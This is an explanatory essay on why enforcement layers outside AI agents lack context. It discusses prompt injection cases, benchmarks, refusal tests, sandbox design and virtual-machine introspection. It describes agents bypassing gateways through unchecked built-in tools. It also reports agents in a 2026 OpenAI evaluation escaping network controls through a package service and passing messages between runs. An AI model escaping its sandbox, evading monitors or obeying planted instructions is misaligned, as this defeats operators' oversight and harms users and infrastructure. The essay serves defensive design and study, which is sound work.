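# The context gap between external enforcement layers and the AI agents they constrain

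## What is the context gap?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf by using tools to run shell commands, edit files, send email or make web requests. These actions can do damage, so developers put checks between the agent and the things it can affect. An enforcement layer is any component that can allow, refuse, change or hold an agent's action. It may run inside the agent's software or outside it, in a separate service, in the operating system or on the network.

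The context gap is the difference between what an enforcement layer needs to know to judge an agent's action correctly and what it can see and trust. A layer outside the agent is hard for a misbehaving agent to disable, but it receives only a fragment of the history behind each action. A command to delete a file is the same whether the user asked for the deletion, the agent guessed that the user wanted it, or a stranger planted the instruction in a web page. The definition includes trust because an agent can always explain its actions, but the explanation may be mistaken or, if an attacker is steering the agent, false.

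### From a message to an effect

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns this text into action. It passes the model its input, carries out the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. It also writes each event to the session. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses this term for the running log of everything that has happened.

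Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job whose name was the closest match, and tried to delete it. If the job's identifier was abc123, the request would travel as follows.

1. The harness adds the user's message to the session and sends the conversation to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools.
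2. The model replies with a tool call asking for a list of jobs. In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier of its own, the name of a tool and an input.
3. The harness runs the query and returns the list to the model as more text.
4. The model compares the names and emits another call, this time to delete job abc123.
5. The harness forwards that call to the cluster, which deletes the job.

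The model only requests an action on the cluster. For tools of this sort, the application's own code executes the request, as Anthropic explains in its developer documentation.

Most of the conversation is gone by the last step. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a sample call for its July 2026 revision. The call contains a protocol version, a method, the tool's name, its arguments, and the name and version of the client program, but not the user's words. The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now sent on its own.

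### Where a check can sit

Checks can sit anywhere along this route. The closest ones to the model are in its training and its prompt. A developer can train a model to request confirmation before it deletes anything, and an operator can write the same instruction into the prompt, but both work only if the model complies. The next place for a check is the harness process, where permission rules can stop a call before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users accept 93% of these requests and tend to stop reading them. Anthropic therefore added a reviewing model, a separate language model that evaluates the agent's proposed actions in the user's place.

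Further out, a tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools and receives each declared tool call with its arguments. The operating system is beneath the tools, often with a sandbox or virtual machine around the whole agent. The agent's file and network operations must cross the edge of that enclosure, called the isolation boundary. Beyond it, a network proxy or firewall can refuse connections to unapproved destinations. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) sorted existing products by position and found that gateways were the largest group.

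### Policies and the components that apply them

A policy is the set of rules that separates permitted actions and data flows from forbidden ones. Ideally, a reference monitor applies it. This is a checker that runs on every request (complete mediation), that the agent cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for people to verify. The concept dates to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts whose failure would break its security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this base, and treats the model as an untrusted component outside it.

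These ideas come from systems that run fixed programs. A phone app does one job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can grant them at installation. An agent has no fixed job because, as the position paper points out, its user sets the task in ordinary language, often vaguely, and the task can change during the work. For the cluster, the rule that matters is roughly "delete only the jobs the user meant", which a job scheduler can't enforce because it has no field recording which jobs those are.

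*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confinement from authorisation. Confinement ensures that an agent's effects leave its enclosure only through the monitor and only once the monitor releases them. Authorisation is the decision about which effects to release. Isolation can confine even a fully hostile agent if the enclosure holds, but the context gap is a problem of authorisation, which isolation does not help with.

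### What the call leaves open

Several different histories could lie behind the request to delete job abc123.

| What happened before the call | Should the deletion go ahead? |
|---|---|
| The user owns abc123 and named it in the conversation | Yes |
| The user has a single job running, and the agent looked up its identifier | Probably |
| The user has two jobs with similar names, and the agent chose one | Not without asking |
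| The closest name belonged to a colleague's job | No |
| Text in another job's log told the agent to delete abc123 | No |

The tool name and the argument are identical in every row, so a rule that uses only those two fields must produce the same decision for every row, and any single decision will be wrong for some of them. To do better, a monitor needs information about who is asking, what that person said, where the string "abc123" came from, and whose work the deletion would destroy.

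The original incident involved no attack, but Anthropic's system blocks the call because the user may not have meant that job and it could have belonged to someone else. The company lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and exceeds what the user would approve, it misjudges the consequences, an attacker has redirected it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The call can look the same in all four cases. Even the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages, cannot tell whether the agent found abc123 in a query result or made it up, because Anthropic withholds tool results from it.

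A cluster can use ordinary access control to check who owns a job, which works if the agent acts under the user's own limited account. But if the agent holds an administrator's credentials, the cluster allows the operation because the credentials are valid and administrators are permitted to perform it.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an old case of this failure. A compiler at the computing company Tymshare had permission to write in its home directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, but it could not specify which it was using when it asked to open the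 file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its authority for them.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to steer it away from the user's request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Databases long had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its prompt. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

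### The trade-off

A check close to the agent has access to the conversation and the current task, but the agent, or whoever is steering it, can mislead or bypass the check. A check further out is harder to subvert and can cover more of the ways an agent can act, but it has less of the information needed to distinguish legitimate actions from harmful ones.

To estimate coverage, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from an ordinary tool call to a background process that outlives the call that started it. By their analysis, a simple gateway with no other restrictions around it always checks only one of these paths. A monitor in the core of the operating system can check 13, but it works from low-level events, such as the opening of a file, and has no record of which tool or session caused them. Thirteen is the most that a monitor in that position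 can check, and the one product of this kind that they ran missed several actions because it lacked a hook in the right place.

The information side is harder to measure, but *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for programming work. The study examined the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and extracted 1,127 rules whose observance would show up in file contents or system events. Only 26.4% were complete as written, such as a ban on pushing changes directly to the main branch. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Language models did the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. An administrator could write down much of the project knowledge in advance, but approval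 for the current task exists only in the conversation. The cancelled job falls into this task-dependent group.

### Measuring the cost

An enforcement layer can block a permitted action (a false block) or let a forbidden one through (a miss). It could eliminate either error by allowing everything or blocking everything, so neither rate means much without the other. The quick first pass of Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of a set of overeager actions. Adding a slower second look at whatever the first pass had flagged cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are approximate because the overeager set held only 52 actions.

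Much of the research on prompt injection reports results on a common benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments, which are an office workspace, a Slack chat server, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 injection cases, in which the planted text sits in data that the agent's tools return. Ordinary program code then inspects the mailbox or the bank account to see what happened. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. Later versions are larger, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses 949 pairs, so percentages from different papers may not refer to the same cases.

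Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The attack success rate is the share of injection cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Hempel and colleagues show why both measures are needed. Their monitor reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and a strict setting that refused anything that could not be verified under the policy reduced it about as much. But under the strict setting, the agent completed only 42.7% of its benign tasks, compared with more than 80% with no monitor.

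The attack success rate also mixes the agent's behaviour with the layer's. If the agent emits a forbidden call in a fraction *c* of cases and the layer misses a fraction *m* of those calls, the attack success rate is roughly *c* × *m*, assuming one missed call is enough for the attack to succeed. When *c* is close to zero, as it now is in some tests, the result reveals almost nothing about *m*. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 cases per condition, and found no successful attacks even without a defence. A strict gateway could not improve on that, and it cut benign utility from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. *The Same Zero* (2026) warns that a zero attack success rate that depends on the model's own behaviour may not hold when the same system is tested on another benchmark. Its audit also found 11 attacks that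 had succeeded at the level of tool calls but that AgentDojo's official checks had not counted.

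## Why put enforcement outside the agent, and what does that require?

Trained refusal, rules in the prompt and permission checks in the harness stop many bad actions, but they all depend on something that the agent, or whoever is steering it, can influence.

### How enforcement inside the agent fails

Trained refusal varies widely between models. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, adapted from an exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each scenario called for a tool that only the agent's owner was allowed to use, and in two of them the instruction came from poisoned reference material. Each model faced each scenario five times at different randomness settings, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three, or 38%. Another model scored 25%, but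 it completed only four scenarios. A higher price did not ensure more refusals, since the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused half.

With only eight scenarios, one result moves a score by more than 12 points, and the one-in-five rule makes each model look worse than it would on a single attempt. But even the perfect score rests on just 40 clean runs, which, if independent, are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7% per run. Every model also faced the same scenarios, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by tuning an attack to one model.

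A content filter would not have closed the gap. A safety classifier run on the same prompts flagged only four of the eight, because the attacks were ordinary requests from someone with no right to make them. Refusal can also depend on how much other text surrounds a request. In a separate test, *aiAuthZ* placed an instruction to send data out inside a harmless log, then lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at the shortest length and complied at the three longer ones. GPT-5 mini refused every time, and two other models complied every time. The test produced only one result per model at each length, so this is suggestive at best.

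A rule in the prompt may also be missing when the model acts. Each call to the model can hold only a limited amount of text, so the harness may truncate, summarise or drop older parts of the session. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied what this does to rules. Suppose a user tells a repository agent to delete release files only if a verification step succeeds. As logs and comments pile up, the harness may drop the rule, or a summary may turn it into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade. The rule may also survive word for word but refer to the wrong object.

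To measure this, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and varied the position of the rule and the pressure on space. The pressure is

ρ = (tokens competing for space) / (tokens of space available to them),

so at any value above 1 something has to go. A rule in the protected system section survived at every pressure tested, from 0.5 to 3. A rule that sat in the task history as an early message often did not. One AutoGen configuration dropped it once ρ reached 0.75. Another kept it in 43% of cases at ρ = 0.5 and in none at ρ = 3. In OpenHands, one method of shortening the history deleted the rule and another weakened it, once the history passed the length that triggered them.

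These results show that a rule can be lost or damaged, but they don't show how often this happens. In the original recordings ρ never exceeded 0.113, so nothing would have overflowed without the artificial constraint. In a further test of 90 runs on five models, some with the rule missing or damaged, no model proposed an unsafe action.

Before each call to the model, the harness should check that all the active rules fit in the prompt, and stop if they don't. In 48 overload cases, a harness that copied the active rules into every prompt without this check continued with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, it stopped in all 25. The model may still ignore a rule in its prompt, so Santos-Grueiro also recommends that a deterministic monitor enforce structured rules at the point of action.

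A permission check in the harness is deterministic in this sense because it is ordinary code, which a model that can only produce text cannot alter. But a coding agent also has a shell, which often runs under the same user account as the harness, so a shell command may be able to change the harness's settings or stop its process. The threat can also come from outside the agent. *aiAuthZ* cites a vulnerability in a popular coding agent that let a code repository plant configuration, which executed when the agent opened the repository. The paper argues that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too.

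Whether enforcement is outside the agent depends more on what the agent can control than on where the enforcement runs. A separate process on the same machine can be outside if the agent cannot alter it. If the agent holds the password to a remote service's policy database, that service is not outside in any useful sense.

### The original requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the three requirements for a reference monitor and the reason for each. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had protected its computers mainly by keeping outsiders away, which does not help against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run arbitrary programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position. Anderson's panel concluded that the system must limit each program to the data and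 programs its user is authorized to reach.

An attacker who can tamper with the enforcement mechanism can make it approve anything. Any programs exempt from its checks become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. Unless the mechanism is small enough to analyse and test completely, nobody can establish that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program called the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Even counting the supervisor as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams testing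 its security had also broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself.

Anderson did not accept such exercises as a substitute for verification. A team's failure to find a flaw does not show that a system is secure, and neither does an attack success rate of zero on a benchmark.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned these ideas into design principles. Their version of complete mediation extends to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They wanted the mechanism to be simple because its flaws do not show up in normal use, when nobody is trying forbidden routes. They also wanted it to refuse access by default and allow only what is listed as permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and soon draws a complaint, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through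 and may go unnoticed.

Both works contain an early form of the context gap. Anderson assumes that all users are positively identified at all times. Saltzer and Schroeder write that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. On a shared computer in the 1970s, a login password was mostly enough to do this. But a password does not show whose instruction led to an agent's call, so a gateway can intercept every call and still fall short of complete mediation, which also requires identifying each call's source.

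The need for verification also rules out some candidates, such as a model that reviews the agent's calls. It can run outside the agent and see every call, but there is no specification of which actions it will allow under which histories, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy.

### What a security proof has to assume

Few outside monitors for agents come with a proof, and the existing proofs depend on conditions that a deployment may not meet. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states these conditions explicitly. It covers agents that follow a plan. A trusted component turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a monitor then decides whether to allow each tool call and each read.

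Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same things, the user's secrets differ (σ₁ in one run, σ₂ in the other), and the attacker observes a difference. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂), the reference agent can leak that pair too. If an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, it passes even when a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed the same thing. If a planted instruction makes it send a password reset code, it fails, because the reference agent would never send one.

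The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools. Every plan is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. The theorem covers attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. A proof assistant has checked the argument. The fence also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that has lost its email tool cannot reply to the message it just read. Relative security does not measure that loss, so a monitor that refused everything would also satisfy it.

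The theorems hold only if the software running the agent satisfies seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The model chooses each call as it goes |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which rules on one request at a time | The agent has a browser that the monitor does not control |
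| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read | The harness loads a page into the prompt before the monitor has ruled |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The refusal shows up in an error message or a log that the attacker can read |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply to the user loads an image from the attacker's server |
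| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content | Stored memories carry over from one session to the next |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

The agent that tried to cancel the wrong cluster job does not satisfy the first of these, because its model chose each call after reading the result of the last one. Dongol excludes such agents because, without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare them with. The fresh-session assumption has also failed in a real product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature in which text from an untrusted page entered the stored memories and caused later conversations to leak.

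Dongol notes that AgentDojo satisfies two of the assumptions, complete mediation and mediated reads, because its harness checks and then executes every call and every fetch. Results on that benchmark can therefore show how good a policy is, but not whether an agent could bypass the monitor.

### Routes around the check

In real deployments, agents do bypass the enforcement layer, sometimes without any ill intent. *aiAuthZ* connected its gateway to two existing agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never called the gateway. Either route could do the job, and nothing required the model to use the one with a check.

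An operator can deal with this by disabling the overlapping tools and scanning the configuration for any that remain. A stronger measure is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest, according to *aiAuthZ*, is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway and use them only for calls the gateway has approved. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials. This doesn't stop actions that need no credentials, such as deleting a local file.

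A monitor can also check every command and still miss some of the effects, so whether mediation is complete depends on what the monitor counts as an action. Claude Code required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it exempted one that contacted the network as a side effect, and an attack used that command to send secrets from a developer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as a failure of least privilege and information flow, not of complete mediation. That is right if the actions are commands, because the permission system did check the command, but it did not check the network connection that the command opened.

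The most serious case so far involved a service that several sandboxes shared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. But that service could reach the internet, and the agents made it send requests for them. They also used its storage to pass messages between runs that should have been separate.

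The package service was another confused deputy, because the agents used its authority to reach the internet. By Anderson's rule, the service became part of the security apparatus once it could do what the sandbox forbade, so it needed to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. It was instead a large, general-purpose product from another company. Saltzer and Schroeder had also advised designers to minimise shared mechanisms like this one, because each is a potential information path between users. Since the incident, OpenAI has been building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls under which compromising one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

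### Between the check and the action

Even if every action goes through the monitor, the action takes effect after the monitor decides. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If something relevant changes in between, the approval no longer matches what happens. Saltzer and Schroeder were already wary of systems that reuse an earlier decision to save time, because someone may since have withdrawn the authority behind it.

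Dongol gives the example of an agent that reads email and needs the user's approval for each reply. Alice approves a reply, and the monitor records that the agent may send one message. But the agent follows an instruction in the email it has just read and sends Alice's private data instead. The monitor allows this because the approval is still unused. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted to send.

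The fix is to tie the approval to the exact content of the message, so that an unplanned call goes through only if it sends what Alice approved. A small leak remains if the private data is identical to the approved reply. The unplanned call then succeeds and sends the reply one step early, so an attacker who can time messages learns that the two are identical.

The timing of a fence matters for the same reason. If the agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is gone. The agent may also hold private data from earlier work, which a planted instruction could leak even if the fence came just before the agent read the secret. Only a fence before the first untrusted read prevents both leaks.

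For tools, the interval can last for months. *aiAuthZ* mentions a package for connecting agents to an email service that had 15 clean releases before one included code for stealing messages. A review at installation of an earlier version would have missed that code. Scripts pose the same problem on a shorter timescale. If a monitor approves a script by its file name, the contents can change before the script runs. To prevent this, the monitor would have to approve the contents and make sure that the same copy runs.

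### The case for explicit policies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds on these older principles. It aims to prevent prohibited actions whether they result from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals, so the security argument should hold for any model, including a hostile one. The model might also attack the monitor, so the monitor must cope with any request, as the core of an operating system must cope with any call from a malicious program. The monitor can consist of several components, such as a gateway and a network proxy, provided that together they check every relevant action before it happens.

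The paper supports this with 11 real attacks on agents, sorted by the principles they violated. According to its summary, all 11 involved an information flow that the system should have prevented, six involved excessive privilege, and three involved incomplete mediation, although its discussion of the individual cases adds a fourth case of incomplete mediation. The authors chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportions may not be typical, but they suggest that a checkpoint on every route would not have been enough in most of these attacks. The monitor would also have needed information about where the data came from and where it was allowed to go.

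The position paper argues that explicit policies have three advantages over reliance on the model's behaviour. They are interpretable, because a decision can be explained by pointing to the rule behind it. They are analysable, because people can check the rules and the enforcement code against a specification as well as against known attacks. They can also be tightened monotonically. If an administrator only removes actions from the permitted set, every action the old policy blocked stays blocked, provided the rules keep their meaning and enforcement stays correct. Retraining offers no such guarantee, since a model that learns to resist a new attack may become more vulnerable to an old one.

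All three advantages are properties of the policy as written. The rule "administrators may delete any job" has all three and would still permit the wrong deletion on the cluster. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user intended, and treats this as an open research problem.

### Would a robust model be enough?

One objection is that better models will make outside enforcement unnecessary. Outside controls take engineering effort, slow agents down and block legitimate work, while training has made models much harder to mislead. Fable 5's perfect score in the refusal test is some evidence of that progress. OpenAI reported more evidence after the July incident, when it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with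 ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, neither of which had been in place during the incident.

The position paper acknowledges that such defences greatly reduce successful attacks, but gives two reasons not to depend on them alone. The first is that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so authorisation would depend on how the model interprets them. This reason is weaker than it looks, because whoever writes an explicit policy has to resolve the same ambiguity and may do so wrongly. A written rule still fixes one reading in advance, and persuasive text from an attacker cannot change how the monitor applies it.

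The other reason, which has stronger evidence behind it, is that a model's behaviour varies between runs and can change when an attacker rewords the input. Dongol cites work in which researchers got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. Adding a second model as a guard is of limited help, because attackers can design inputs that get past both. A fixed rule about recipients does not fail in this way, because persuasive text in the prompt has no effect on it.

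The paper concludes that developers should use both a robust model and an independent monitor. The model can plan and interpret, while the monitor authorises the actions that matter. A robust model reduces the number of forbidden calls that reach the monitor, and the monitor limits the damage from those that do.

### Will capable models escape anyway?

The opposite objection is that outside enforcement will fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The obvious evidence is the OpenAI incident, in which agents found and combined previously unknown flaws without direction from any outsider.

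The position paper responds that the incident shows a failure to apply the principles rather than a flaw in them. The sandbox blocked direct connections but left an indirect one through the package service, so mediation was incomplete. The service's writable storage connected runs that should have been separate. The agents also had more access than they needed, because permission to fetch packages let them make arbitrary requests.

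That diagnosis is convincing, but it was made after the event. It would also fit almost any escape, since an agent that gets out has found a route without an adequate check. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The reply is useful only if a developer can tell in advance whether a boundary meets the requirements, which is why Anderson demanded a mechanism small enough to verify. A package manager with many features does not meet that demand. A purpose-built service that only hands out files from an approved list, with no internet connection and no storage that agents can write to, might come much closer. It is not yet known whether such boundaries would hold against the most capable agents, and the incident does not settle the question, because the agents there faced a much larger target.

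Narrow interfaces also limit what an agent can do. OpenAI gave its agents the package service because some tasks required extra software. An approved list would have to include packages whose need becomes clear only partway through a task. The position paper leaves this problem open.

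## What does a monitor lose by standing outside?

Engineers faced the trade-off between protection and context long before AI agents, when they began to run whole operating systems inside virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer. A program called the hypervisor runs it and controls its access to the real hardware, while the operating system inside, called the guest, runs as if on its own computer. An intruder who takes over the guest cannot switch off a security tool that runs outside it. The tool can also read all of the guest's memory, but it has to work out what the bytes represent.

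### The semantic gap

Chen and Noble's 2001 paper *When Virtual Is Better Than Real* proposed moving ordinary operating systems into virtual machines and placing security services underneath. Some of these services can be built without knowing how the guest operating system works. For example, a log that can replay everything the machine did only has to record a starting state, the inputs from outside and their exact timing. A service that checks files for tampering is harder to build because the hypervisor handles disk blocks, and only the guest's conventions define how those blocks form files. Chen and Noble called this mismatch the semantic gap.

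The gap also makes it harder to tell who did what. A monitor inside the guest operating system may be able to detect that one user has changed another user's file. A monitor beneath it has no built-in concept of users or files and has to reconstruct both. In effect it must duplicate part of the operating system, and Chen and Noble thought this might become impossible once an intruder had modified the original.

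Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* described the choice facing designers of intrusion detectors. A detector on the host computer had an excellent view of the host's software, but an intruder who gained control of the host could blind the detector or make it report false data. A detector on the network was much harder to attack, but it had to infer what was happening inside the host from network traffic, which an attacker could shape to make that difficult.

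Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted to combine the host detector's view with the network detector's safety. Their method, virtual machine introspection, uses a hypervisor to keep the guest from altering the detector (isolation), let the detector read the guest's entire state (inspection), and stop certain operations before they take effect (interposition). Isolation and interposition roughly match Anderson's requirements that a checker be tamper-proof and always invoked. Inspection goes beyond those requirements to give the detector context.

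The hypervisor was also better suited to Anderson's remaining requirement, that people be able to verify the checker. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of introspection by Jain, Baig and colleagues, compared a version of the Linux kernel, which had about 12 million lines of code, with a version of the Xen hypervisor, which had half a million. Between 2006 and early 2014, researchers had reported 903 vulnerabilities in Linux and 24 in Xen. Half a million lines is still a lot to verify, but the difference explains why so much research moved monitors out of the guest.

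### Listing processes from raw memory

An administrator who wants to know which programs are running in a Linux guest can run `ps` inside the guest to list them. A monitor outside the guest has only the processor's registers and the contents of memory, so it might build the list as follows.

1. It reads the register that gives the location of the current page tables. These translate the addresses that the guest's software uses into locations in memory, and without them the monitor cannot reliably follow a pointer from one record to the next.
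2. It looks up the address at which the kernel's list of processes begins. The kernel's developers publish such addresses as symbols.
3. It lays the kernel's definition of a process record over the bytes at that address. The definition shows which bytes hold the user's number, which hold the scheduling priority, and so on, for more than 50 fields.
4. It reads the fields it wants, follows the pointer to the next record, and repeats until it has been through the list.

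Every step uses knowledge that is not in the memory itself. If the monitor has the wrong definition, it will read one field as another, and definitions change often. In 2014 a new version of Linux came out every two or three months, and a different compiler could rearrange the fields even when the source code had not changed. The monitor may also find a temporary inconsistency if it reads the list while the kernel is updating it.

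The monitor also has to assume that the list is complete. Linux keeps one list of processes for reporting and another for deciding what runs next, so a process can be missing from the first and still run. To find hidden processes, the monitor can search all of memory for anything that resembles a process record, but this took earlier systems from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. Most therefore searched only at intervals, and a short-lived process could start and finish between searches. Even a complete list may mislead. *Introspections on the Semantic Gap* (Jain, Baig and colleagues) notes that it is difficult to verify that the program name in a record describes what the process is running.

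### Honest and hostile guests

The monitor relies on a process list that the guest maintains for its own use. This works well if the guest's kernel still behaves as its developers intended. But an intruder who controls the kernel also controls the list, so the monitor can report false information even though it remains safe from attack itself.

Jain and colleagues found this dependence in every solution to the semantic gap that they surveyed. Some tools learn the layout of the kernel's records from a clean copy of the operating system and assume the monitored guest will behave the same way. Others place a small reporting program inside the guest, where the hypervisor can protect its code, but the program still gets its process list from the guest's kernel. Jain and colleagues note that relying on the guest often contradicts the reason for introspection, which is that the guest may be compromised.

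Jain and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of interpreting the memory of a guest that can be trusted, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the same task when the guest may be misleading the monitor, and they knew of no solution.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already seen this danger, and they treated everything that their prototype, Livewire, read from the guest as tainted. Altered data structures might let a guest escape a rule that relied on them, but they were not supposed to harm the monitor in any other way. One Livewire module, the "lie detector", checked for deception by running commands such as `ps` inside the guest and comparing the output with what it found in memory. A mismatch revealed tampering anywhere in the guest. This was especially effective against the rootkits (tools that conceal an intrusion)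 in their tests, all of which could hide processes. But if an intruder falsifies a record that both the command and the memory check depend on, the results will agree and the module will miss the tampering.

Later work looked for evidence that a hostile guest could not easily fake. Srivastava, Singh and Giffin, in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, argued that a monitor needs "an honest view of the monitored object", and that the object itself cannot provide it. Their system watched the requests that programs made to the kernel and the hardware operations that followed, both visible from outside, rather than using the kernel's records. It then checked whether each request led to the operations that an unmodified kernel would have performed. It detected a test program that recorded keystrokes, and slowed applications by 0% to 25%. Pfoh, Schneider and Eckert likewise argue that monitors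 are harder to circumvent when they derive the guest's state from knowledge of the hardware.

Another approach relies on the guest having to keep working. Researchers changed individual fields in a kernel's records and noted which changes crashed the kernel. An intruder can't falsify those fields without crashing the system, so a monitor can rely on them to recognise a record. Signatures built from these fields may flag some memory that isn't a real record, but they are meant never to miss one.

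An untrusted system can also supply context that someone else can check. Jain and colleagues describe InkTag, a design in which a trusted application runs on an operating system that may be hostile. When the application asks the operating system to map a file into its memory, it also reports the request to the hypervisor. The operating system must then identify for the hypervisor which of its memory changes serve that request. The hypervisor checks that the changes affect the right region and that the contents match stored fingerprints of the file. The operating system's report saves the hypervisor from searching for the connection, and a false report fails the check. The design depends on a trusted application that can report what it requested, which an ordinary introspection tool does not have.

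### Moving the monitor back inside

Outside monitoring is slow as well as hard to interpret. For each check, execution has to switch from the guest to the hypervisor, often on to a separate virtual machine that holds the monitor, and back again. Sharif, Lee and colleagues, in *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (2009), tried to combine the speed of a monitor inside the guest with the protection of one outside.

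Their hypervisor gives the monitor a protected region of memory within the guest. From there the monitor can read the kernel's memory directly, but the kernel cannot read or change the monitor's. Execution can enter the region only through fixed gates, where the monitor checks the processor's record of recent jumps to confirm that the call came from the expected place in the kernel. Overhead fell from 690% to 13% for a monitor that checked every new process, and from an average of 46.10% to 4.15% for one that intercepted every system call (a program's request to the kernel).

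A monitor inside the guest still faces the same semantic gap as one outside, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge. It must not run any of the guest's code, because an attacker might have altered it, so it has to interpret the kernel's data structures by itself. Distance from the guest explains why outside monitoring is slow, but not why reliable interpretation is difficult. Similarly, if a developer moves a check on an agent into the harness, the check receives the conversation sooner and in full, but the conversation may still contain an attacker's text.

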